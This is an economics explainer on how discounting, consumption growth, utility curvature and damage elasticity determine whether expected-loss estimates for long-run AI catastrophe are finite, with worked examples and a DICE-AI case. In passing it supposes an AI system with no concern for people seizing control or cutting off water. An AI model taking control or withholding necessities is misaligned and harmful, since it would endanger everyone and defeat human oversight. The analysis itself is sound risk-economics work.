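# Discounting and Expected-Loss Estimates for Long-Run AI Catastrophe

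## How an expected-loss estimate is built and where discounting enters

An expected-loss estimate is the probability of a harm multiplied by the damage it would do. When the harm could occur in any of many future years, the analyst calculates this product for each year, weights it, and adds up the results. Discounting means giving later years less weight than earlier ones. Economists make such estimates for climate change and, more recently, for catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, including human extinction.

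Over long horizons, the weights given to future years can matter more than anything else in the estimate. Suppose two analysts agree that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would destroy goods worth $100 trillion. Both therefore expect a loss of $100 billion a year. One discounts later losses at 3% a year and gets a total of about $3.3 trillion. The other weights every year equally over an infinite horizon and gets an infinite total.

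### Adding up the years

Each year's entry uses four numbers: the probability of a catastrophe that year if humanity is still around, the damage it would do, the probability that humanity is still around (the survival probability, S), and the weight. The figures in the table are invented. The catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and its damage starts at 1,000 units of goods and grows by 2% a year along with the economy. A separate danger has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. The discount rate is 3%.

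| Year | Probability | Damage | Survival | Weight | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,020 | 0.990 | 0.943 | 9.52 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1,040 | 0.980 | 0.915 | 9.33 |

The three years add up to 28.6 units, or 30.3 with every weight set to one. That difference of about 6% is much smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the probability. Over a thousand years, the same figures give 495 units with the weights and about 17.5 million without them.

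With time running continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

L = ∫₀^∞ p(t) · D(t) · S(t) · w(t) dt

Here L is the expected loss, p(t) the yearly probability, D(t) the damage and w(t) the weight. The extinction hazard m is the chance per year that humanity goes extinct, given that it has survived so far. If m is constant, the probability that humanity survives to time t is S(t) = e^(−mt).

The table describes a catastrophe that can recur, such as an AI-driven attack on power grids. At 1% a year, a thousand years would contain ten such attacks on average. Extinction can happen only once, so its probabilities across all years cannot add up to more than one. If its hazard is 1% a year, for example, the chance that it comes in year 3 is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01. An infinite expected loss from extinction must therefore come from the size of D(t), which now includes everything later people would have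 had, rather than from repeated disasters.

There is another way to set up the terminal case, which avoids a separate damage term. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add up human welfare over time and let extinction risk act through survival:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) · S(t) dt

C is consumption, u(C) is the welfare it produces, and ρ is the discount rate on later welfare. The loss is the difference between this total and the total with S(t) fixed at one. The shape of S depends on the disaster. If an AI system with no concern for people takes control, S drops to zero at once. If the system learns only later how to stop providing something people need, such as fresh water, S stays at one until that date and then drops. Side effects of rapid growth that slowly become more dangerous would lower S gradually.

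### The Ramsey rule

The two integrals use different units. The expected loss in the opening example is in dollars' worth of goods, while Growiec and Prettner work in welfare, so a discount weight that suits one does not suit the other. Ramsey (1928) drew this distinction in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely for being later, though he worked out the consequences of doing so in the second part of the article. At a rate of about three quarters of a percent, he noted, welfare now counts twice as much as welfare a century later and four times as much as welfare two centuries later. He added that this rate need not match the one for money, because the value of an extra pound to people changes with their spending.

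Connecting the two rates requires a utility function, which turns consumption into welfare. The usual choice is

u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or log c when θ = 1,

where c is consumption per person. The number θ is the curvature of utility: how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra unit of goods adds c^(−θ) to welfare. At θ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next unit, and at θ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

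A thought experiment from the economist Anthony Atkinson, described in Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change*, shows what different values of θ imply. Money goes from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000, but some of it is lost on the way. Someone who would accept a loss of up to 60% has a θ of 1, and someone who would accept up to 80% has a θ of about 1.75. Estimates from behavior vary widely. Greaves cites a range of 2 to 4 from people's insurance choices and values of 1.3 to 1.4 from British taxes in the late 1990s. Growiec and Prettner run their AI scenarios with θ at 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, and prefer values above one.

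The link between the rates now takes only a few steps. Take one extra unit of goods at time t. It adds c(t)^(−θ) to welfare at that time, which counts today as

e^(−ρt) · c(t)^(−θ).

If consumption per person grows at the rate g, then c(t) = c(0) · e^(gt), and the expression becomes

c(0)^(−θ) · e^(−(ρ + θg)t).

One extra unit today is worth c(0)^(−θ). Dividing the later value by today's value leaves e^(−(ρ + θg)t), so the weight on goods falls at the rate

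r = ρ + θg.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. In Ramsey's own, more general version, the marginal utility of consumption (the value of one more unit) falls at a rate equal to the interest rate minus ρ. With the utility function above, marginal utility falls at the rate θg, so the interest rate equals ρ + θg.

If pure time preference is zero, growth is 2% and θ = 1.5, the rule gives r = 0 + 1.5 × 2% = 3%. After 35 years, people consume about twice as much as today, and an extra unit of goods does them roughly 35% as much good. After a century, it does them roughly 5% as much good. The analyst who reported $3.3 trillion may therefore care about people in the year 3000 exactly as much as about people now. The analyst who reported infinity may hold the same ethical view but have mistakenly applied the zero rate for welfare to goods. A zero rate for goods would be right only if consumption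 stayed flat.

Climate economists had a similar dispute. The Stern Review, a 2007 report for the British government, used ρ = 0.1%, θ = 1 and g = 1.3%, which makes r = 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used ρ = 1%, θ = 2 and g = 2%, which makes r = 5%. A loss of goods a century away weighs about 37 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. According to Greaves, this difference accounts for almost all of their disagreement over how fast to cut emissions.

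The rule gives the right weight only for small losses, because its derivation adds or removes one unit of consumption and leaves everything else in place. Greaves makes this point about global climate policy, and it applies with more force to a disaster that wipes out half of everyone's consumption. With θ = 1.5, the true welfare loss from such a disaster is about two thirds larger than the estimate from valuing every lost unit at the pre-disaster rate. For losses that large, it is safer to calculate welfare directly, with and without the catastrophe, and discount only for ρ and survival. The rule also assumes that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount.

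### Four reasons to give later losses less weight

Pure time preference, ρ, gives later welfare less weight only because it comes later. Ramsey rejected it, but many economists use it, and the ethical dispute is still open.

The term θg lowers the weight of later losses because later people are expected to be richer and so to miss a given quantity of goods less, not because they count for less. If they turned out poorer, g would be negative and the term would raise the weight of later losses. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, objects that time is only a proxy for growth here, and a poor one over long and uncertain horizons. His objection also applies to AI, since forecasts of growth under advanced AI range from ordinary rates to explosive growth.

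S(t) accounts for the chance that nobody will be there to suffer the loss. Analysts often fold it into the discount rate, since a constant hazard m multiplies each year's entry by e^(−mt), exactly as a time preference of the same size would. Stern's 0.1% was an allowance for extinction from causes other than climate change. *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the whole discount rate on future lives equal to the yearly chance of catastrophe. Combining m with time preference doesn't change the arithmetic, but calling the result a discount rate can mislead, because ρ expresses a value judgment while m is a fact about the world that policy might change. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, compare the risk of calamity to the risk that a borrower defaults, and would include it in the description of the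 payoff rather than in time preference. Keeping m separate is also useful in an estimate of AI risk, because it lets readers see how much a safety measure that lowers m would be worth.

Uncertainty about the discount rate can lower the effective rate for distant losses. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 5%, with even odds. A loss a century away then has a weight of either 0.37 or 0.007, which average to 0.19. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give it a weight of only 0.05. The high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the average weight by then, so the effective rate falls toward 1% over time. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998, and Brody and Hughston show that for any finite set of constant rates, the effective rate approaches the lowest one in the long run. Later losses still get less weight than present ones, but the weight falls more slowly than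 the average rate would suggest. Averaging the weights is contestable, however. Greaves reports that another economist, Christian Gollier, reached the opposite result by comparing projects according to their value at a future date, although most participants in the ensuing debate now accept something close to Weitzman's conclusion.

### When the total is finite

A sum over more and more years converges if it settles toward some finite figure, and diverges if it eventually passes every finite bound. The geometric series is the simplest example of both. In it, each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio q:

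1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1) = (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q), for q other than 1.

If q is between zero and one, qⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so the sum approaches 1/(1 − q). If q equals one, the sum is n, which grows without limit.

At a discount rate of 3%, q is 1/1.03. If the first loss comes a year from now, losses of $100 billion a year have a present value of $100 billion ÷ 0.03, or about $3.3 trillion, as in the opening example. About 95% of that total comes from the first century. At a rate of 0.1%, the total is $100 trillion, and less than a tenth of it comes from the first century. At a rate of zero, the total reaches $10 trillion after a century and $100 trillion after a millennium, and it keeps growing.

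Any positive constant discount rate, however small, gives a steady stream of losses a finite total. Greaves mentions this in reply to people who want pure time preference only to avoid infinities, noting that a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent would be enough. The reply is correct but doesn't much help someone who needs an estimate, because the total is the yearly loss divided by the rate, so halving an arbitrary rate doubles the total.

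A discount weight that shrinks toward zero does not always keep the total loss finite. Brody and Hughston find that if the possible discount rates follow an exponential distribution with average L, the averaged weight is 1/(1 + Lt), which falls so slowly that a constant yearly loss still has an infinite total. A ceiling on welfare does not solve the problem either. With θ = 1.5, the utility function never rises above 2, but endless years at nearly 2 still add up to an infinite total. Ramsey also assumed a ceiling, which he called "bliss," but he added up how far each year fell short of it, and that total can be finite.

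Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, describe pure time preference as a compromise that economists accepted, despite their ethical misgivings, because without discounting they had to compare infinite totals. Some of these comparisons are still possible. Growiec and Prettner observe that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so it is better than any future that ends on some date. But this ranking doesn't establish how much anyone should pay to improve the odds of the better future.

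Growth raises the ratio q. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a family line that grows by a fraction n each period under a constant extinction hazard m, with no other discounting. If each member's welfare stays constant, q is (1 − m)(1 + n), and total expected welfare is finite only when q is below one. For a population growing by 1% a year, this requires a hazard above about 0.99% a year. Damage measured in goods behaves the same way. If the $100 billion loss grows by 2% a year and the discount rate stays at 3%, the total rises from $3.3 trillion to $10 trillion. With growth of 3% or more, the total is infinite.

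## When growing output makes the expected loss infinite

The same catastrophe can destroy more value in a richer world. If an AI-driven attack stops the payment system for a month, the value of the lost goods depends on how much the economy would have produced that month. In a simple model, the catastrophe destroys a fixed share of one year's output and can happen again in later years. A 1% rise in output then raises the damage by 1%, so the damage elasticity ε is one. If damage rises faster or slower than output, the condition for an infinite expected loss is different.

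Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and grows by 2% a year, entirely because each person consumes more. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys 10% of that year's output. Output returns to trend the following year, and humanity is certain to survive. The expected loss in the first year is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion.

### The total in money

The expected loss at time t is $10 billion × e^(gt), since damage grows with output. The weight on goods is e^(−rt). Writing A for the first-year expected loss, the total is

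L = ∫₀^∞ A · e^(−(r − g)t) dt = A / (r − g), if r is greater than g.

With r at 5%, the total is $10 billion ÷ 0.03, or $333 billion. At 3% it is $1 trillion, and at 2.1% it is $10 trillion. If r equals g, growth cancels the discounting, so every year adds $10 billion and the total is infinite. If r is below g, each year adds more than the year before.

As the previous section showed, a zero discount rate on goods makes the total loss infinite even if the economy never grows. Without growth, the total diverges linearly, rising by $10 billion each year. With 2% growth, the undiscounted total diverges exponentially, reaching about $3.2 trillion after 100 years and about $11,000 trillion after 500.

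Official discount rates can be close to the growth rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) examined the rates in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the British government's guide to appraising public projects. They expect consumption per person to grow by 1.5% a year, and recommend a discount rate of 3% for most projects over the first 30 years. The University of York (2026) reports that the government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. But for projects that bring benefits mainly when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness, Freeman and Groom recommend only 1.5%, falling to 1% after 30 years and 0.75% after 75.

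A program to prevent AI catastrophes would plausibly qualify for these lower rates. If growth stays at 1.5%, the $10 billion loss adds $10 billion a year for three decades and a rising amount after that, totaling about $1.6 trillion by year 125. The schedule stops there, and Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit welfare analysis for longer periods because small errors in the rate compound. The $1.6 trillion is probably too high, since the rates fall partly because growth might slow, and slower growth would also reduce the damage. Freeman and Groom found a similar inconsistency in current practice, where some departments forecast growth in benefits that doesn't match the growth rate assumed in the official discount rate.

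### The same losses in welfare

Now suppose that the catastrophe cuts everyone's consumption by the same share, d. With the utility function from the previous section, each person loses

u(c) − u((1 − d)c) = c^(1−θ) · [1 − (1 − d)^(1−θ)] / (1 − θ).

The part after the dot depends only on d and θ, so it stays the same from year to year. The loss changes over time only through c^(1−θ), which grows at the rate (1 − θ)g. (At θ = 1 the loss is −log(1 − d), however rich people are.) After discounting for pure time preference, the yearly loss shrinks at the rate ρ + (θ − 1)g, and the total is finite only if

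ρ + (θ − 1)g > 0.

Substituting the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + θg, into the money condition, r > g, gives the same result. The Ramsey rule is accurate only for small losses, but the welfare derivation shows that this result holds for any loss smaller than total consumption, and that the share lost affects only the size of the total. For a 10% loss at θ = 1.5, valuing every lost unit at the pre-disaster rate understates the harm by about 8%. The figures below omit this correction and are in today's dollars.

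With ρ = 0 and g = 2%, the total depends on θ:

- At θ = 1.5, the yearly loss shrinks by 1% a year and the total is $1 trillion. When people get 1% richer, they lose 1% more goods, but each unit matters 1.5% less to them.
- At θ = 1, these effects cancel. Every year adds $10 billion, so the total diverges linearly.
- At θ = 0.7, the lowest value in Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the yearly loss grows by 0.6% a year. The total is about $1.4 trillion after a century and $32 trillion after five, and it diverges exponentially.

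Faster growth therefore lowers the total when θ is above one. Growiec and Prettner think that full automation could push output growth toward 20% to 30% a year, the historical pace of growth in computing power. With θ = 1.5, ρ = 0 and g = 20%, the total is $100 billion, a tenth of the total at 2% growth. After 35 years of such growth, a catastrophe would destroy about 1,100 times as many goods as one today, but each unit would be worth about 1/36,000 as much to the people losing it.

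That is little reason to worry less about explosive growth. The calculation holds the probability and the share destroyed constant, and fast AI-driven growth could raise either. It also assumes that everyone gets richer at the same pace. If automation sends most of the gains to the owners of computers and robots, other people's consumption might barely grow. Their losses would keep nearly all their weight, and if ρ = 0, the total loss for a group whose consumption never grows is infinite at any θ.

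A growing population tightens the condition. If the number of people grows at the rate n, total output grows at g + n, and the money total is finite only if r exceeds g + n. In welfare terms, more people suffer each later loss, so the condition becomes

ρ − n + (θ − 1)g > 0.

In the example with θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0, population growth of 0.5% a year doubles the total to $2 trillion, and growth of 1% makes it infinite. Whether n belongs in the condition is an ethical question. Growiec and Prettner include it when society's goal is total welfare and leave it out when the goal is average welfare. n may also be small. Freeman and Groom's longer *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* cites official British projections in which the population grows by 0.24% a year until 2034 and by 0.1% a year until 2054, then shrinks.

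### Whether zero time preference makes the loss infinite

If later people's welfare is not discounted, whether the expected loss is infinite depends on θ and on how consumption and population change. With a constant population and steady growth that never ends, the loss is infinite if θ is one or less and finite if θ is above one. If the population grows, the loss is infinite whenever n is at least (θ − 1)g. If consumption stays flat, it is infinite at every θ. If consumption shrinks forever, it is infinite when θ is one or more, because each lost unit then becomes more valuable at least as fast as the number of lost units falls.

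Part of the confusion may come from the infinite welfare totals that Cai and Nitta discuss. The loss is the difference between total welfare with and without the catastrophe, and that difference can be finite even when both totals are infinite. At θ = 1.5, a catastrophe in the far future would barely lower the welfare of the very rich people living then.

The other source is discounting money at ρ, the mistake in the previous section's opening example. An analyst who chooses a ρ of zero and then sets r to zero in the money formula gets that example's expected loss of $11,000 trillion over 500 years. But setting r equal to ρ in a growing economy implies that θ is zero, so an extra dollar is worth as much to a very rich person as to a poor one. By year 500, people are about 22,000 times richer than today. The expected loss that year is $220 trillion in goods, but at θ = 1.5 it does only as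 much harm as a loss of $67 million today. Valued this way, the losses over all 500 years total $993 billion.

A small positive ρ doesn't fix the mistake, because discounting money at ρ gives an infinite total whenever ρ is no higher than the growth rate. Growth here is 2%, and most proposed values of ρ are lower. With ρ at 0.5%, this method still gives an infinite total, while the correct total at θ = 1.5 is $667 billion.

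The opposite mistake is to apply the rate for goods to losses already measured in welfare, which counts the effect of rising incomes twice. At θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0, this would give $250 billion instead of $1 trillion. British guidance avoided this problem for health by using a separate rate of 1.5%, which is the old 3.5% rate without the 2% it included for rising incomes. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money each year and discount it like everything else. They note that if the money value of health rises by 2% a year, the two methods give practically the same answer. An estimate of AI risk could use either method for deaths and injuries, as long as it doesn't mix them.

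### What value θ has

If ρ is zero and growth is 2%, the total in the example is $500 billion divided by θ − 1. This is finite only if θ is above one, and most of the evidence suggests that it is. The *Technical Annexes* collect British estimates of θ and surveys of experts. The totals in the last column come from applying the example's formula to each value of θ.

| Source of the estimate | θ | Total loss |
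|---|---|---|
| Insurance purchases | 2.19 | $420 billion |
| Response of consumption to interest rates | 1.58 | $860 billion |
| Pooled British estimates | 1.53 | $940 billion |
| Current income tax schedule | 1.52 | $970 billion |
| Survey of economists, mean | 1.35 | $1.4 trillion |
| Surveys of life satisfaction | 1.32 | $1.6 trillion |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 1.25 | $2 trillion |
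| Survey of economists, median | 1 | infinite |

The methods measure different things. The tax estimate assumes that governments tax rich and poor so that they give up equal welfare, but real tax systems also reflect lobbying, tax avoidance and the need for revenue. The insurance estimate depends on how much people dislike risk to their own wealth, which may not be a good guide to how society should value consumption in different centuries. The pooled figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.44 to 1.61, which excludes 1, but it relies on the assumption that all the methods estimate the same number. Freeman and Groom don't fully accept that assumption, which is partly why they settled on 1.25, within a plausible range of 1 to 1.5.

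Other evidence is closer to the borderline. Estimates from foreign aid can be below one, according to the *Technical Annexes*, and these may be relevant to a global catastrophe because they concern transfers between countries. But they may simply reflect how little voters care about foreigners. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrects them for publication bias, which had inflated them. The corrected average is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. However, these studies deliberately separate dislike of risk from willingness to shift consumption over time, and the Ramsey rule needs the second. The result therefore applies to θ only if the same number describes both.

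More data may not settle the value of θ. Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating how the value of money falls as income rises rests on strong assumptions, which users don't always recognize, and suggests that analysts have to use judgment. Ethical arguments also support different values. The *Technical Annexes* describe a rule under which no generation should envy another after allowing for differences in productivity. This rule supports a θ of 1 or 2, depending on whether generations compare absolute or relative positions.

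If ρ is zero, this uncertainty about θ can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose an analyst gives a 99% chance to θ = 1.5, where the total is $1 trillion, and a 1% chance to θ = 1, where it is infinite. The weighted average is then infinite. Any positive ρ makes the total at θ = 1 finite, but still very sensitive to ρ. It is $2 trillion at 0.5% and $10 trillion at 0.1%. With Freeman and Groom's recommended values for all three parameters (ρ = 0.5%, θ = 1.25 and g = 1.5%), the total is about $1.1 trillion. They also subtract half a percentage point from the discount rate to allow for rare economic disasters, which raises the total to about $2.7 trillion.

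### Growth that eventually stops

All of these totals assume that output grows at a constant rate forever, which is hard to believe. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. At 20% growth, the economy would reach the same size in less than 900 years. Karnofsky expects growth to end in stagnation, in an explosion that quickly reaches physical limits, or in collapse.

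One objection is that growth doesn't have to use more material, since people could keep finding better uses for the same atoms. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies by calculating how valuable those uses would have to be. The economy could reach the required size through a single experience worth 10⁷¹ times everything the world now produces in a year. Someone who valued it that highly and didn't mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. He concedes that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible. A commenter in a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On* similarly concedes that although most people find the atom argument intuitive, their intuition doesn't establish where the physical limit is. Still, 2% growth is only a couple of centuries old, and assuming it will last another ten thousand years requires a strong argument.

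A limit that far away hardly affects expected losses if θ is comfortably above one. At θ = 1.5 and 2% growth, about 95% of the total comes from the first 300 years. But a plateau within the next few centuries would change the total a great deal.

If output stops growing after 500 years, the annual expected loss levels off at about $220 trillion. The undiscounted money total then grows linearly instead of exponentially, but still without limit. The same thing happens in welfare terms when θ is below one.

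When θ is above one and ρ is zero, the total expected loss is finite only because each generation is richer than the last and so less affected by the loss. If output stops growing, the total becomes infinite. Suppose θ is 1.5, ρ is zero and growth stops after 100 years. The first century contributes $632 billion. After that, the expected loss stays at about $3.7 billion a year, so the total reaches $3.9 trillion by year 1,000 and keeps rising. Once growth ends, zero pure time preference makes the expected loss infinite whatever θ is, provided that humanity lasts forever and the yearly probability never falls toward zero. Discounting money at ρ is also correct from that point on, because the Ramsey rule reduces to r = ρ when g is zero.

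A positive ρ then keeps the total finite as long as the population isn't growing faster than ρ. But most of the total may come from after the plateau. In the same example with ρ at 0.1%, the total is again about $3.9 trillion, and roughly 85% of it comes from after growth stops.

The level of output at which growth stops also affects the expected loss. Suppose AI raises growth to 20% a year for 50 years before output hits a limit. With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0, the expected loss is about $67 million a year once growth stops, and the total would take more than 13,000 years to reach $1 trillion. The total is still infinite, but a planner with a horizon of a few thousand years could ignore that. A collapse would increase the harm. If consumption fell permanently to a tenth of today's level, the yearly expected loss would be $1 billion in goods, but at θ = 1.5 each unit would matter about 32 times as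 much as now, so the harm would equal that of losing $32 billion a year today.

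## Damages that do not rise in proportion to output

Damage may not stay a fixed share of output as the economy grows. If an AI-driven attack ruins a particular set of old dams, rebuilding them costs about the same whether world output is $100 trillion or $1,000 trillion. An attack that disables AI systems might destroy 5% of output in one decade but 20% if it happened a few decades later, when those systems run more of the economy. Both cases can be described by the damage elasticity ε, the percentage by which damage, measured in goods, rises when output rises by 1%.

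### The condition for a finite total

With a constant population, output grows at the rate g, so damage grows at the rate εg. The weight on goods falls at the rate ρ + θg. If A is again the expected loss in the first year, the expected loss at time t counts today as

A · e^(εgt) · e^(−(ρ + θg)t) = A · e^(−(ρ + (θ − ε)g)t).

The total is A / (ρ + (θ − ε)g), and it is finite only if

ρ + (θ − ε)g > 0.

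Setting ε to one gives the previous section's condition. If the population grows at rate n, the condition becomes ρ + θg − ε(g + n) > 0.

The table continues the earlier example, with a first-year expected loss of $10 billion, θ = 1.5, ρ = 0 and g = 2%.

| ε | Damage if the catastrophe comes in year 100 | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 trillion | $333 billion |
| 0.5 | $27 trillion | $500 billion |
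| 1 | $74 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 1.5 | $201 trillion | infinite |

At ε = 1.5, damage grows by 3% a year and each unit of goods loses 3% of its value a year, so every year adds $10 billion to the total. A ρ of 0.5% would bring the total down to $2 trillion. At higher values of ε, the amount added each year grows. Faster economic growth therefore lowers the total when ε is below θ and raises it when ε is above θ.

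Nobody can estimate ε for AI catastrophes from past cases, because there haven't been any. A richer society can afford more backups and spare equipment, which lowers ε, but it may also rely on a few shared AI systems for most of what it does, which raises ε.

### Harms that are fixed in welfare

Suppose the catastrophe kills a million people and leaves the economy intact. If people today would give up $10 million in goods to avoid each death, the damage is $10 trillion, and a 0.1% yearly chance again makes the expected loss $10 billion.

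Now suppose that each death does the same harm to welfare whenever it happens. As incomes rise, it takes more dollars to match that harm. With θ = 1.5 and 2% growth, the equivalent sum rises by 3% a year, reaching about $200 million per death after a century. The damage elasticity ε is therefore 1.5, and it would equal θ at any other value of θ too. When ε equals θ, the growth term drops out of the condition and leaves only ρ > 0. If ρ is zero, the total is infinite whatever the value of θ.

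An analyst might instead raise the money value of each death by 2% a year, in line with income. That makes ε equal to one and the total $1 trillion. But because dollars are discounted at 3% a year, each death then counts for 1% less with each year of delay, and a death a century from now counts for 37% as much as one today. Someone who set ρ to zero to treat later people equally would probably not want that result.

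### When the damage share runs out of room

When ε is above one, the share of output destroyed keeps rising. In the example, the share starts at 10% and, at ε = 1.5, grows by 1% a year, reaching 100% after about 230 years. Beyond that point, the formula implies that the catastrophe destroys more than the economy produces, so the share needs a ceiling.

For losses this large, an analyst also has to calculate welfare directly. The next table compares that calculation with the shortcut of pricing every lost unit at its pre-disaster value. It uses ε = 1.5 until the share reaches its ceiling and ε = 1 after that.

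| Largest share the catastrophe can destroy | Total at pre-disaster values | Total calculated from welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.6 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 90% | $3.2 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| 99% | $3.3 trillion | $22 trillion |
| 100% | $3.3 trillion | infinite |

The shortcut gives similar estimates for a 90% loss and a 99% loss, but people living on what remains would notice the difference. The last row is infinite because, when θ is one or more, the utility of zero consumption is minus infinity, so even one year without consumption is infinitely bad.

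The share of output lost in an attack on automated services might level off at about 50%, if people could still do half of the economy's work without them. Because the share stops rising, the total discounted expected loss is finite under the same condition as for proportional damage.

### Additive damage in climate economics

Climate economists have argued over a similar choice. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, compared two formulas for the harm from a temperature rise of T degrees, both with θ = 2:

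multiplicative: u = −(1/C) · (1 + αT²)

additive: u = −(1/C + αT²)

C is consumption, which starts at one, and α sets the size of the damage. In the multiplicative formula, which most climate models use, warming acts like a proportional cut in consumption, so the same warming harms welfare less when people are rich. In the additive formula, it does the same harm however rich they are, as in the example of the deaths.

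Weitzman chose α so that 2°C of warming costs 2% of consumption today. He then asked what share of current consumption people would give up to prevent 4°C of warming 150 years from now, with ρ = 0 and 2% growth. They would give up 0.4% under the multiplicative formula and 7.5% under the additive one. The formulas are identical at today's level of consumption, so the whole difference comes from how growth enters each one. Under the multiplicative formula, giving up 7.5% of consumption would be worthwhile only to prevent 18°C of warming.

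The additive formula also produces a damage share that rises toward 100% without reaching it. At 4°C, warming does as much harm as losing 7.5% of consumption at today's income, 62% after 150 years of growth and 97% after 300. However large the economy becomes, people are never better off than they would be with about 12 times today's consumption and no warming. Growth can't shrink the yearly welfare loss, so the total loss is infinite if the warming lasts forever and ρ is zero. A finite total therefore depends on the share levelling off below 100%, rather than leaving people with an amount that stops growing.

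Weitzman doesn't say which formula is right. He thinks the multiplicative formula suits effects such as higher food prices and more air conditioning, while the additive formula suits harm to health and biodiversity, which wealth can't easily replace. By the same reasoning, the multiplicative formula would suit an AI catastrophe that interrupts production, and the additive formula would suit one that kills people or permanently takes away their political freedom.

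The economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson reached the additive formula in a different way. In *An Even Sterner Review* (2007), they did not strongly object to the Stern Review's low discount rate but argued that the debate had neglected relative prices. Their utility function has two goods, ordinary consumption and an environmental good that warming damages. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace the other, at 0.5. At that value, if ordinary consumption grows by 2% a year and the environmental good doesn't grow, the environmental good's relative price rises by 4% a year. They also set θ at 2, so with ρ = 0 the discount rate on ordinary goods is also 4%, and the two rates cancel.

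Weitzman showed that with these two values, Sterner and Persson's function is the additive formula. He also reported that when they put it into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, they got far stricter recommended limits on emissions than Nordhaus had, even with ρ at 1.5%. The form of the damage therefore still matters when the rate of pure time preference is fairly high.

### Permanent cuts in output and in growth

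The losses considered so far last one year. Suppose instead that a catastrophe permanently lowers output by 10% and growth then continues at 2%. If it happens today, it costs $10 trillion in the first year. At θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0, each later year's loss counts for 1% less than the one before, so the discounted losses add up to $1,000 trillion. If such a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the total expected loss is about $100 trillion, a hundred times the total for one-year losses.

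The formula is now A / (ρ + (θ − 1)g)². The condition for a finite total hardly changes, but the total is much more sensitive to the parameters, because halving the expression in brackets quadruples it. Deep and frequent catastrophes, however, change the condition, because each one leaves people poorer, which makes the next one worse. If every catastrophe permanently halved output, a yearly probability above about 2.4% would make the total infinite, although the economy would usually still grow from one century to the next.

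This form may not fit ordinary destruction, because countries tend to rebuild, but it might fit an accident after which governments permanently ban a useful class of AI systems. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes something similar in DSICE, a version of the climate model DICE in which the climate can tip into an irreversible state once warming passes a threshold. Tipping has a yearly hazard rate, and the extra damage builds gradually to a level that nobody knows in advance.

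A permanent cut in the growth rate is worse, because the gap in output widens every year. If growth falls today from 2% to 1.9%, the loss is about $1,050 trillion, roughly as much as from losing 10% of output forever. If it falls to 1%, the loss is $20,000 trillion, and if it falls to 0.1%, $380,000 trillion. With ρ at zero and θ above one, the total loss is infinite unless growth stays positive after the catastrophe. If output shrinks, the yearly loss increases over time.

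A government might cause this kind of harm with AI by using automated surveillance to permanently suppress research and competition. If such a regime would halve growth, a 0.1% yearly chance of it gives an expected loss of about $1,800 trillion.

Physical limits to growth would change these results. Suppose output can never exceed 7.4 times today's level, which the economy would reach after a century of 2% growth. At 1% growth, it would get there a century later. The delay costs about $5,300 trillion, but output is the same in both cases from year 200 onward, so the total loss is finite even at ρ = 0. A catastrophe that permanently lowered the limit would still cause an infinite loss at ρ = 0.

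### DICE-AI, a current case

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added an AI sector to DICE. Their model, DICE-AI, covers AI's effects on growth, emissions and climate damage, but not catastrophes that AI causes directly. It is useful here because AI changes the damage share in two opposite ways.

The share of output lost to climate change is

[0.58 + 0.42 · (K₀/K)^0.17] · h(T),

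where K is the stock of AI capital, K₀ is its starting value and h(T) is the share lost at a warming of T degrees without AI's help. Better forecasts and warnings reduce the damage as K grows, but by no more than 42%. At 3°C, for example, AI could bring the loss down from 3.12% of output to 1.81%. If temperature stayed fixed and AI capital grew in step with output, the damage elasticity would begin at about 0.93. But growth also raises emissions and therefore temperature, which pushes the share up.

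Ye and colleagues ran two scenarios. In the modest one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year. In the fast one, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. Without stricter climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the modest scenario and 0.8°C in the fast one.

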